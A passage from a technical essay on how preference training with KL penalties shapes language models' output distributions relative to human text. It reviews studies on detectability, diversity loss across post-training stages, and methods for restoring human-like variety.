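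If the judge prefers A for both prompts, the best policy also wins 75%, but its pooled replies are all A. Because the judge's preference doesn't depend on the prompt, the pooled replies alone determine the average score, so a model can't score higher than people unless its pooled replies differ from theirs.

A judge's preference for lists in every reply must show up in the pooled text. If people used lists in 1% of replies and a trained model used them in 40%, the pooled total variation would be at least 0.39. But if the judge prefers whichever answer fits the prompt, that preference need not show up in the pooled text at all.

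Most judges probably have both kinds of taste, in which case a marginal match gives up only part of the possible gain. Suppose A scores 1 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, while B always scores 0. People average 0.3, and always answering A averages 0.6. The best model with a perfect marginal match answers A to the first prompt and B to the second. It averages 0.5, so it keeps two-thirds of the gain.

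However, a change in how often users send each prompt can break a perfect marginal match at the highest score. In the original example, suppose 60% of users send the first prompt instead of 50%. The best policy now gives A in 60% of its replies, while people still give A in 50%.

Blau and Michaeli's argument about small changes in the data applies here. A marginal match holds under every small change in the mix of prompts only if the model also matches people on each prompt. When each prompt has a single highest-scoring reply, the best policy always gives that reply, so it matches people on each prompt only if they always give it too. An exact marginal match is therefore unlikely in practice, though the mismatch may be small.

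### The KL penalty as rate plus divergence

The two-prompt example also reveals an exact link between preference training and the rate-distortion-perception problem. Let X be the prompt, Y the model's reply, and π_Y the model's pooled distribution of replies. Suppose that the reference R is a single distribution of text that doesn't depend on the prompt. For any prompt and reply,

log [π(y|x)/R(y)] = log [π(y|x)/π_Y(y)] + log [π_Y(y)/R(y)]

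Averaging over prompts and the model's replies gives

E_x[KL(π(·|x)‖R)] = I(X; Y) + KL(π_Y‖R)

The identity is standard in information theory, and its use here is an original derivation. The first term on the right is the rate, which is the information the reply carries about the prompt. The second term is a perception measure, which is the divergence between the pooled replies and the reference.

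Liang and colleagues write the usual training loss for realistic compression as a weighted sum:

λ_r I(X; X̂) + λ_d E[Δ(X, X̂)] + λ_p d(p_X, p_X̂)

Here X̂ is the reconstruction and the three λs are weights that the developer chooses. The KL-regularized objective has the same form, with the reply in place of the reconstruction and R in place of the distribution of originals. The negative of the judge's score replaces distortion and has a weight of 1, while the rate and the divergence each have a weight of β. A compression developer can vary the weights on rate and divergence separately, but in the KL-regularized objective they stay equal when β changes.

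In the table, R is the distribution of people's answers. The first two rows come from the two-prompt example, and the last two from the rainy-Sunday question asked in ten phrasings.

| Model | Average KL penalty | Rate | Divergence of pooled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to the first prompt, B to the second | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A to both prompts | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One fixed reply per phrasing, pooled to match people | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
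| Always bread | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

The first two models have the same penalty of log 2, although one matches people's pooled text perfectly and the other never outputs B. A KL penalty therefore can't distinguish a model that fits each answer to its prompt from one that gives the same answer to every prompt.

If the divergence and the rate had separate weights, a heavier weight on the divergence would favour marginal match. A heavier weight on the rate would favour variety on each prompt, because the entropy of replies given the prompt equals the entropy of the pooled replies minus the rate. Slocum and colleagues instead propose separating the penalty into a cross-entropy and an entropy.

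The rate is also penalized for different reasons in the two problems. A compression system has to send every bit through a channel, whereas a chat model is already given the prompt. The objective penalizes the model for using the prompt only because R does not depend on it.

### When the reference depends on the prompt

Real reference models do respond to prompts, and so do people. If the reference is π_ref(y|x), with pooled distribution π_ref,Y(y), the average penalty becomes

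KL(π_Y‖π_ref,Y) + I(X; Y) − E[log (π_ref(y|x)/π_ref,Y(y))]

The average in the last term is over prompts and the trained model's replies. It gives credit to replies for following the prompt in the ways the reference already does.

Suppose people answer A to the first prompt 90% of the time and B to the second 90% of the time, and the judge shares their preferences. The best policy again gives A to the first prompt and B to the second. Its rate is 0.69 nats and its credit is 0.59 nats. Its pooled replies match people's, so its penalty is the rate minus the credit, which is only 0.11 nats when computed from unrounded values. The same policy would have a penalty of 0.69 nats against a reference that gave A and B equally often to both prompts.

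The rate minus the credit is never negative, because it equals a KL divergence that measures how much the model and the reference differ in the prompts they pair with each reply. The average penalty is therefore at least as large as the divergence of the pooled replies, so if the penalty is small, the model's pooled text must stay close to the reference model's.

When the reference depends on the prompt, the objective resembles the stricter compression problem that Salehkalaibar and colleagues studied, which requires realism for each encoded message. Under squared error and without shared randomness, meeting that requirement takes no more bits than perfect pooled realism, but no similar result holds for a judge's preference. In the original two-prompt example, a model that matches people perfectly on the pooled text can win 75% of its comparisons with them, but a model that matches them on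 each prompt wins only 50%. A compression system can choose which originals share a message, whereas a chat model has to answer the prompts that users send.

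## How far trained models are from human text, and which stage of training moves them

A win rate gives only a lower bound on the distance between a model's text and human text. Measuring the actual distance requires samples of both. Several research groups collected such samples in 2026, and some of these groups sampled models at each stage of post-training.

### Continuing the same human opening

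In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, and had them continue the text. They tested pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained ("aligned") version, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation.

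They first measured how much of each continuation appears word for word in a large corpus of public text from before 2023. For each word, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the corpus, and averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of writing, the human continuations overlapped most with the corpus, followed by the base models' and then the aligned models'.

The drop from base to aligned models is better evidence than the drop from human text to base models, because the corpus may contain some of the human originals. That would inflate the human score, and the largest drops occurred where the corpus overlapped most with the source of the texts. But the base models' score may also be partly due to reciting memorized passages. Low overlap isn't a fault in itself, since an original writer would have it too.

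The researchers also ran the continuations through programs that detect machine-written text. Pangram, the most accurate detector, flagged 98.5% of the aligned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag aligned text more often, and it was also unreliable on human text.

Ignoring sampling error, the total variation distance between the aligned and base continuations is at least 0.89, because the gap between Pangram's two rates is a lower bound on that distance. Even a 99% win rate against the base model would require a distance of only 0.86.

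The 9.2% figure may understate how much base models' writing differs from people's. Detectors are probably trained mostly on assistants' output, because that is the machine-written text people encounter, so they may miss the oddities of base model text. Anand and colleagues also used a language model to screen out degenerate base continuations, so the figure covers only the better ones.

### Why a detector can succeed where readers fail

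The newest general-purpose models can detect machine-written text themselves. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and asked who wrote it, without tools or examples. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as the detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Human and machine text in these datasets are therefore at least about 0.97 apart.

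The datasets include text from many older models. But on 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the rest of the fiction. The researchers also had 34 models, released between September 2024 and October 2026, write stories, news and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. So current models from the three largest labs write in ways that differ clearly from each other and from people.

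Some of the clues are trivial. According to the models' explanations, GPT models leave out the Oxford comma, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Total variation counts these habits as much as differences in ideas, because it depends only on how reliably a clue distinguishes the texts.

Small differences also add up over a long text. Suppose a model uses a certain construction in half its sentences and people use it in 30% of theirs, with each sentence independent of the others. Someone who sees one sentence can guess its origin correctly 60% of the time, but someone who counts the construction over 50 sentences and guesses "model" if it appears in 20 or more is right 93% of the time. So the distance between whole documents can be close to 1 even when individual sentences look nearly the same.

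Readers who don't know what to count don't get this benefit. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to rate news fragments on a scale from certainly machine-written to certainly human. The average ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly, and all six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the midpoint.

This is weak evidence that readers can't tell the difference. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if the 2,318 judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 were of human text, and a modest ability to separate the two could easily go unnoticed. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have produced at least 5,270 judgments. The newest model was GPT-4o, from 2024. The more experienced annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*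 were usually right.

Even if the null result replicated perfectly, it would be consistent with the detectors' success. Total variation depends on the best possible test, and a reader's guess is only one test, so readers' failure to tell the texts apart doesn't show how close the texts are. A reader who judges one fragment at a time also can't notice that a model keeps writing the same thing.

### Fiction: too wild before post-training, too tame after it

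*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for that kind of repetition by having four versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue human stories. The versions were the base model and the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The study used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops, and 100 from a website where anyone can publish.

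They measured style with a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts in similar styles get similar numbers. They also measured how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic, since people tend to linger on a subject and then jump. For the *New Yorker* stories, the results were:

| Measure | People | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
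| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variance of style across stories, relative to people | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied six times as much as people's, which fits Zucchet and Linderman's theorem that imperfect pretraining leaves a model too varied. After SFT, the variance was close to the human level, but the style itself was further from human style than the base model's.

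The comparison of variances is a little unfair because it sets one model against many authors, and any single author would also vary less than the whole group. However, the researchers also compared five continuations of the same opening by the same model. The variance among these continuations fell to 0.83 times the base model's after SFT and to roughly 0.4 times after the later stages. The prompt format also changed between the base model and SFT, since the base model received only the story and the later versions received an instruction in a chat template.

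The emotional content is harder to interpret. A classifier labeled about 20% of human sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. For surprise and curiosity the figures were 21%, 33% and 13%, and for neutral sentences 29%, 13% and 45%. By these percentages, the final model is closer than the base model to human text on conflict and on surprise and curiosity, and equally far from it on neutral sentences, but in the opposite direction. Li, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless write that the final model is further from people than the base model.

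Post-training also moved three other model families toward human text on this measure. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41% of the human *New Yorker* sentences, 55% to 68% of those from the base versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and 33% to 39% of those from the instruction-tuned versions. So post-training moves models away from human text on some properties of a story but not on others.

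The distance also depends on which human writing the model is compared with. The share of conflict and surprise is 26% in workshop stories and 23% in website stories, much lower than in *New Yorker* stories. The final OLMo model's share differed from the human share by about 21 percentage points for *The New Yorker* but by only 6 or 7 for workshop and website stories. The model wrote in nearly the same style for all three kinds of story it continued.

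### Surprise and entropy

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared the next sentence of professionally written stories with the sentence that each of 28 open models wrote instead. Each model scored both sentences by average negative log-probability per token, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. On *New Yorker* stories, the human sentence typically scored 2.1 to 2.3 times as high as the model's own sentence for base models, and 2.1 to 3.9 times as high for instruction-tuned models.

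Sui's conclusion that models write with two to four times less entropy than people doesn't follow from the ratio of the scores. A model's score for its own text estimates its entropy, but its score for human text is a cross-entropy, which equals people's entropy plus the KL divergence from people to the model. In the rainy-Sunday example, the leaning model scores people's replies at 1.67 nats and its own at 1.09, a ratio of 1.5, although people's entropy is only 1.2 times the model's. The ratio would be above one even if a model had the same entropy as people but spread its probability differently over texts.

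Sui recognizes that text has an advantage when scored by the model that wrote it, and so relies mainly on a measure of how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence. On this measure too, models' sentences depended more on what came before than people's did. The differences between base and instruction-tuned versions were less consistent. On *New Yorker* stories, the log-probability ratio grew with instruction tuning in nine of eleven pairs, all but Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small. The gap between models and people in dependence on the story so far grew in only seven pairs and shrank in three.

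### The same names again and again

Repetition is easier to measure in character names than in style. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked 20 models to write stories in four languages, each based on five pictograms. They then calculated how often two randomly chosen characters from one model's stories had the same name. The average was 7.3%, the rate expected if names were drawn at random from about 14 equally common ones. A model typically gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters. Letting models reason before writing didn't make the names more varied.

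They compared the characters' names with birth registries. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births. Novelists don't choose names in the same proportions as parents, so this doesn't measure the distance from human fiction, though it seems unlikely that one in six characters in human fiction is named Leo. Because the count pools stories across languages, it is evidence of poor marginal match as well as a lack of variety on each prompt.

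### Inside the human range, but covering only part of it

A model's responses can all resemble human text and still leave out much of what people write. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured resemblance and coverage separately. They converted human and model responses into embeddings, then counted how many human responses had a model response about as close to them as their human neighbors were, and how many model responses had a human response that close. The first count falls when a model misses things people write, which also raises forward KL, and the second falls when a model writes things people don't, which also raises reverse KL.

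One study tested five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on thinking of new uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. At temperature 1, between 92% and 97% of the models' responses on each task were within the human range, slightly more than for a fresh sample of people. But the models' responses covered only 50% to 55% of the human responses, whereas those from an equally large sample of people covered 89%. The models mostly missed unusual responses, such as fan fiction with characters from outside Harry Potter's world.

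Yang and colleagues found that the models' coverage of object uses, averaged over two temperatures, was 21% of the human figure under a strict definition of closeness and 60% under a loose one. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so their result doesn't establish that post-training caused the gap.

In *SlopBench* (2026), models used a more varied vocabulary than the matching human corpus in all 72 combinations of model and type of text. For emails, where the lengths were similar, the models' lexical diversity scores ranged from 107 to 150, compared with 101.5 for people. Mistral Large had average lexical diversity but constantly repeated its opening phrases, and counting different words would have missed this repetition.

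There is some evidence that stronger models write less varied text than people do. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares teaching materials written by people with materials from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even after the researchers prompted for variety, the models' texts were 66% more alike than the human texts in short word sequences and 27% more alike in meaning. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), stories that passed through a chain of human writers got lower ratings than stories from a chain of AI writers, but differed much more from one another.

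### Which stage narrows the output

To find which stage of training moves a model away from human text, researchers need copies of the model from before and after each stage. The leading labs don't release these copies, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

Early work suggested that reinforcement learning reduces the diversity of a model's output. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues compared models after SFT with the same models after RLHF. According to a summary by Skobelev and colleagues, RLHF reduced diversity in text summarization, both among responses to one prompt and between responses to different prompts, but made no meaningful difference in general instruction following.

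Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which diversity collapses can differ even between versions of one model. They studied three versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model. Think is trained to reason at length before answering, Instruct is trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the responses differed in meaning.

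| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Base model's diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. The Think model lost nearly all of its diversity during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that loss to the model's SFT examples, about 2.3 million responses written by only two other models. The Instruct model was trained on examples from a wider range of sources and lost more during DPO.

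The comparison is partly confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT. Training on broader data then restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. This supports the view that the data matter, but it also means that Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of a large fall and a partial recovery. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded checkable answers and had no KL penalty, so its small effect is little evidence about reinforcement learning from preferences.

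RL-Zero kept its diversity but gained little in judged preference. On story prompts, it retained about 100% of the base model's diversity, and a language-model judge preferred its stories to the base model's about half the time. The final Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of their comparisons with the base model, but had 63% less diversity.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, on six tasks where a program can check correctness. On a test of following exact formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on one programming test, less than 10% did. They had no such check for stories or opinions.

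All these percentages are relative to the base model, not to human text. Style varied six times as much in the OLMo 32B base model's text as in text by human authors, so a model could lose 62% of its base diversity on some measure and still be more varied than people. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which makes output less varied. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model.

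### Was the narrowness there all along?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, agree that responses become alike during SFT, but argue that SFT only reveals preferences the model acquired in pretraining. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, responses to the same open-ended question were already very similar in meaning after SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only a little more similar.

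They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors about other topics, and asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five, the model settled on a favorite image that appeared in none of the examples. When the researchers added one training example with the favorite image for a topic, the model used that image in 48% to 92% of its metaphors. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model still called time a river. Base models also converged on preferred answers under certain prompts.

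Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their results contradict the second claim, since the model learned an implausible image for time after five to seven copies of the example. Real post-training uses millions of examples, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a case where thousands of similar stories produced a recurring plot.

The experiment also has no human comparison. Many people would also say a river if asked for a metaphor about time. If they did so as often as the model, the model would be matching them, and the convergence would come from the question. A base model that narrows its answers after a prompt asking for a particular kind of answer may just have inferred what text comes next.

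### Collision probability and training on human answers

If SFT narrows output because of what its examples contain, then examples that reflect the full range of human answers should have the opposite effect on a model that is too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues tested this. They measured diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

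C(P) = Σ P(y)²

On the rainy-Sunday question, the chance that two answers are identical is 0.30 for people and 0.42 for the model that leans toward bread. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the human one, here 1.4. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers repeat more often than people's, and a ratio below 1 means that they are too varied. Long texts almost never match exactly, so for those the researchers score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 instead of checking whether the two are identical.

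Collision probability doesn't depend on which replies are common. A model that replied with the film 10% of the time, bed 20%, bread 30% and the oven 40% would have the same collision probability as people, 0.30, but its total variation distance from them would be 0.4. A ratio of 1 is therefore necessary for matching people but far from sufficient.

Closeness in KL divergence does guarantee a similar collision probability. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

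|C(human) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(human‖model)

The proof treats a pair of responses as a single outcome. Collision is the average of a similarity score between 0 and 1 over such pairs, so the gap in collision between human and model text can't exceed the total variation distance between human pairs and model pairs. The KL divergence between pairs is twice that between single responses, so by Pinsker's inequality this distance is at most the square root of the single-response divergence. For the leaning model, the gap is 0.12 and the bound is √0.39, or 0.62.

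The bound uses the forward divergence, which SFT on human text reduces. However, the bound is rarely informative for long responses. A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when the divergence is below 1 nat, which is about 0.003 nats per token for a 300-token response.

The researchers also show that training on a small amount of data can make a model either less varied or more varied. Suppose someone estimates a fair coin's bias by counting heads in ten tosses. The estimates are right on average, but most are too high or too low, and two tosses of a lopsided coin match more often than two tosses of a fair one. The average collision probability is therefore 0.55 instead of 0.50. In contrast, a model that hasn't yet learned which of the four rainy-Sunday replies are popular, and gives them all equally often, is too varied, with a collision probability of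 0.25 instead of 0.30.

The main experiment fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt named a demographic group and gave a question with its answer options. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratios of all four stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level but got worse at first, reaching 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

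On programming problems, the two Gemma models initially wrote programs that were less varied than people's, and the two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied. The median ratios for the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 is the human level. Fine-tuning on programs that people had submitted moved all four toward 1. So instruction-tuned models aren't always less varied than people, and SFT doesn't inherently reduce their variety. None of this training used preferences. Preference training would bring back the effects of typicality bias and of the objective itself.

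Free text is also much harder to match than answers to a multiple-choice survey. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* describes models trained on human teachers' feedback on students' work, with no judge. Questions appeared in 27% of the teachers' comments and in 41.5% of the comments the models wrote after SFT. A model that fully minimized the training loss would have asked questions as often as the teachers did, so the excess comes from imperfect learning.

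## Whether preference can be raised while human-like spread is kept

Fine-tuning on people's answers can bring a model's variety close to the human level, but it isn't designed to produce answers that judges prefer. Several recent methods are designed to do both. Some target variety among good answers, so that every answer a judge accepts comes up often, while others target human proportions, so that each answer comes up as often as people give it. If the film and bread are the acceptable replies to the rainy-Sunday question, variety among good answers means giving each half the time. Human proportions mean 40% film, 30% bed, 20% bread and 10% oven, whatever the judge thinks of them.

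### Changing the reward or the penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed why the standard objective concentrates on a few replies, change the reward so that the exact solution spreads out. They call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Two replies y and z are equally likely at the optimum when

r(y) = r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

The developer first decides which replies count as good. Among the good replies in a batch, MARA picks one that the reference model often gives and uses it as the anchor z. It then sets the rewards of the other good replies by the formula, so rarer replies get a larger bonus. The remaining replies keep their original rewards.

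Suppose the film and bread count as good and β is 0.1. The film is the anchor, with a reward of 1, and bread gets 1 + 0.1 × log 2, or about 1.07. The optimal model then gives each reply half the time, which keeps variety among good answers but loses the human ratio of two to one in favor of the film.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA made language models and a model for designing molecules more diverse with no loss of quality. But in the example, the average original score falls from 2.0 to 1.5 because MARA ignores differences between replies that pass the threshold. The score would not fall if all good answers were equally good, as on mathematics problems with checkable answers. MARA also gives each acceptable wording, rather than each idea, the same probability. If a hundred acceptable wordings suggest a film and only one suggests baking, the optimal model suggests a film 99% of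 the time.

Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty and maximizes

E[r] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy part, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy part. The standard objective is the case α = β. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

A larger α therefore weakens the influence of the reward. In the earlier example of two equally common replies and a 60–40 split among raters, the favored reply's share is 98% when α is 0.1, 88% when α is 0.2, and 60% when α is 1.

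Slocum and colleagues call the result at α = 1 proportional representation, but the proportions reflect raters' preferences rather than how often people write each reply. In the earlier case where 70% of people write a reply and 60% of raters prefer it, a model with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives that reply 62% of the time. Raising α also flattens the reference model's proportions. If the judge rates the film and bread equally, the model suggests the film only 1.07 times as often as bread at these settings, although people suggest it twice as often.

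With the original rainy-Sunday scores and β = 0.1, the optimal models compare as follows:

| Method | Film | Bed | Bread | Oven | Average score | Entropy (nats) | Total variation from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying people | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Standard objective | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| MARA | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
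| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 25% | 9% | 63% | 3% | 1.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at higher sampling temperatures. In one of their quality tests, GPT-4o mini compared the model's responses to 500 requests with those of an older GPT-4. Soft Preference Learning increased diversity with a smaller loss of quality than raising DPO's temperature did. In the two-sentence stories about a doctor, DPO at temperature 1.4 produced many non-words, while Soft Preference Learning reached similar diversity with far fewer. But the tradeoff remained, as quality still declined at large values of α, and the best results came from values between β and 1.

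Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. If each update treats that probability as a fixed number, training follows the gradient of Σ r(y) log π(y), which is the pretraining objective with rewards in place of human frequencies. If rewards aren't negative, the model's probabilities become proportional to them, so a reply with a reward of 2 comes up twice as often as one with a reward of 1, no matter how many people write either. Adding a KL penalty moves the result toward the reference model.

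In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) keep the reward but replace the reverse KL penalty with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. Training then repeatedly uses samples from the initial model. On mathematics and database queries, the change raised both the share of problems solved on the first attempt and the share solved at least once in several attempts.

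GX-Chen and colleagues found that a forward penalty alone doesn't make all good answers common, but an answer doesn't have to be common to appear in one of several attempts. On the rainy-Sunday question at β = 0.1, a forward penalty leaves the film reply at 3.9%, so sixteen draws include it 47% of the time. With the reverse penalty, only about one in 700 sets of sixteen draws would include it. However, *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken or replace the KL penalty and reports that they often destabilize training, which lowers first-attempt accuracy or produces high rewards without real quality.

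### Asking one model to play several roles

A developer can also train the model to produce variety only on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one such method, MoDA. During training, the model answers the same prompt six times, each time with an instruction assigning it a different numbered role. Each reply earns points for quality and a bonus for how much it differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five.

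The bonus could encourage strange or irrelevant answers, so a reply receives it only if its quality score passes a threshold. The threshold is the worst score among five replies from the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their best and average scores. The reward also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting.

When asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B trained with MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model. Training also raised a measure of semantic diversity by 156% across four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, and average accuracy on seven general tests by 10.3 percentage points. MoDA outperformed the strongest competing method too, scoring 0.482 on diversity against 0.274, with accuracy 7.0 points higher.

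MoDA improved accuracy and variety together, but its reward doesn't depend on how often people give each answer. If most people would say navy or sky blue, a model that names 40 shades in 100 replies may be more varied than people are. Without a role number, the model gives its single standard answer, so the variety helps only users or programs that supply one.

### Matching proportions that the developer chooses

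Matching human proportions requires a target share for each kind of answer. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Meta that accepts any such target. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a program computes the share P that falls in each category. In the simplest version, each response receives a reward of P\* − P, where P\* is the target share for its category. A version derived from forward KL gives P\*/P − 1, and one derived from reverse KL gives log P\* − log P. If a category has a target of 20% but a current share of 5%, the three rewards are 0.15, 3 and 1.39.

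The researchers combined these rewards with a reward for correct answers and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two mathematics tests and one programming test. The categories were five human languages for mathematics and five programming languages for programming. One target divided the responses equally among all five languages, and the other divided them equally among only three.

| Test | Accuracy when training rewards only correctness | Median accuracy when training also matches a target |
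|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

The ranges cover both targets and four reward formulas. For the equal target, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence was below 0.005 nats on GSM8K and below 0.008 on MATH. Rewarding only correctness instead concentrated responses in Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests.

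Matching a target reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 points compared with training only for correctness. This is probably at least partly because the model is better in some languages than in others. For example, one programming target excluded Python and C++, the model's two strongest languages. If a model were equally accurate in all five languages, matching the mix would not in itself reduce accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't isolate this effect, because the model also chose which problems to answer in which language.

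In some runs, the share of a category that the target required fell below 2%. If no response in a group belongs to that category, the method cannot reward it. The targets in these experiments were artificial, but a developer who knew the human shares could use those as targets instead.

### What one-sided training does to the other view

A model with a narrow default could still serve people with different views if it adopted another view on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether one-sided training preserves this ability. The test used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that represent opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism.

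They trained twelve copies of a model, one toward each end of each of six dimensions. They tested the copies on 1,536 questions held out of training, including every question about work or family. They trained Llama 3.1 with SFT and RLHF, GPT-4.1 mini with SFT and DPO, and Gemma 4 with SFT.

The default measure was how often a model chose the trained side with no instruction. Steerability was the share of questions on which it chose either side when told to. Recognition was the share on which it could identify the action that matched each view. After SFT, Llama 3.1 had almost completely lost its steerability:

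| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After extra recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either view when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which action fits each view | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The results were nearly the same for work and family questions, so the effect carried over to new topics. Steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed, which suggests that the model usually failed to identify the requested answer rather than refusing to give it.

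The last column shows results after Dierking and colleagues trained the narrowed models to identify which action fitted a stated principle. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, so one-sided training had made the ability hard to use but had not erased it. Similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts may account for some of the recovery.

The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant fully adopting the requested view. When Llama was told to take the side it had not been trained on, its average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so it still argued for that side on average. In a second experiment, on political survey questions, steerability fell only from 46% to 31%.

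Stronger training pressure generally made the default more one-sided. RLHF models chose the trained side 52% of the time when the KL penalty weight β was 0.2, and 92% when it was 0.001. At β = 0.001, they still chose it 93% of the time when a quarter of the preference labels favored the other side, and 70% when the labels were split 55–45. This fits the earlier calculation that a weak penalty turns a modest majority into near unanimity.

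The effect of the penalty on steerability is less clear. In the DPO experiments, steerability stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05). But in free-text answers from the RLHF models, steerability fell with longer training, and models with a weaker penalty were easier to steer, with an average rating of 5.38 at β = 0.001 and 4.31 at β = 0.1. Each setting had only one training run per dimension and side, so some of these differences may be random.

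### Maximizing reward with a target mix of views

To keep several views in the default answers, Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to the standard objective:

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − γ KL(p‖q)

Here p is the model's mix of perspectives on a prompt, q is the mix that the developer wants, and γ is the weight on matching it. They prove that the optimal model keeps the standard optimum's relative probabilities for replies within each perspective. Only the mix of perspectives changes. If p₀ is the standard optimum's mix, the new mix is

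p(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(β/(β+γ)) q(s)^(γ/(β+γ))

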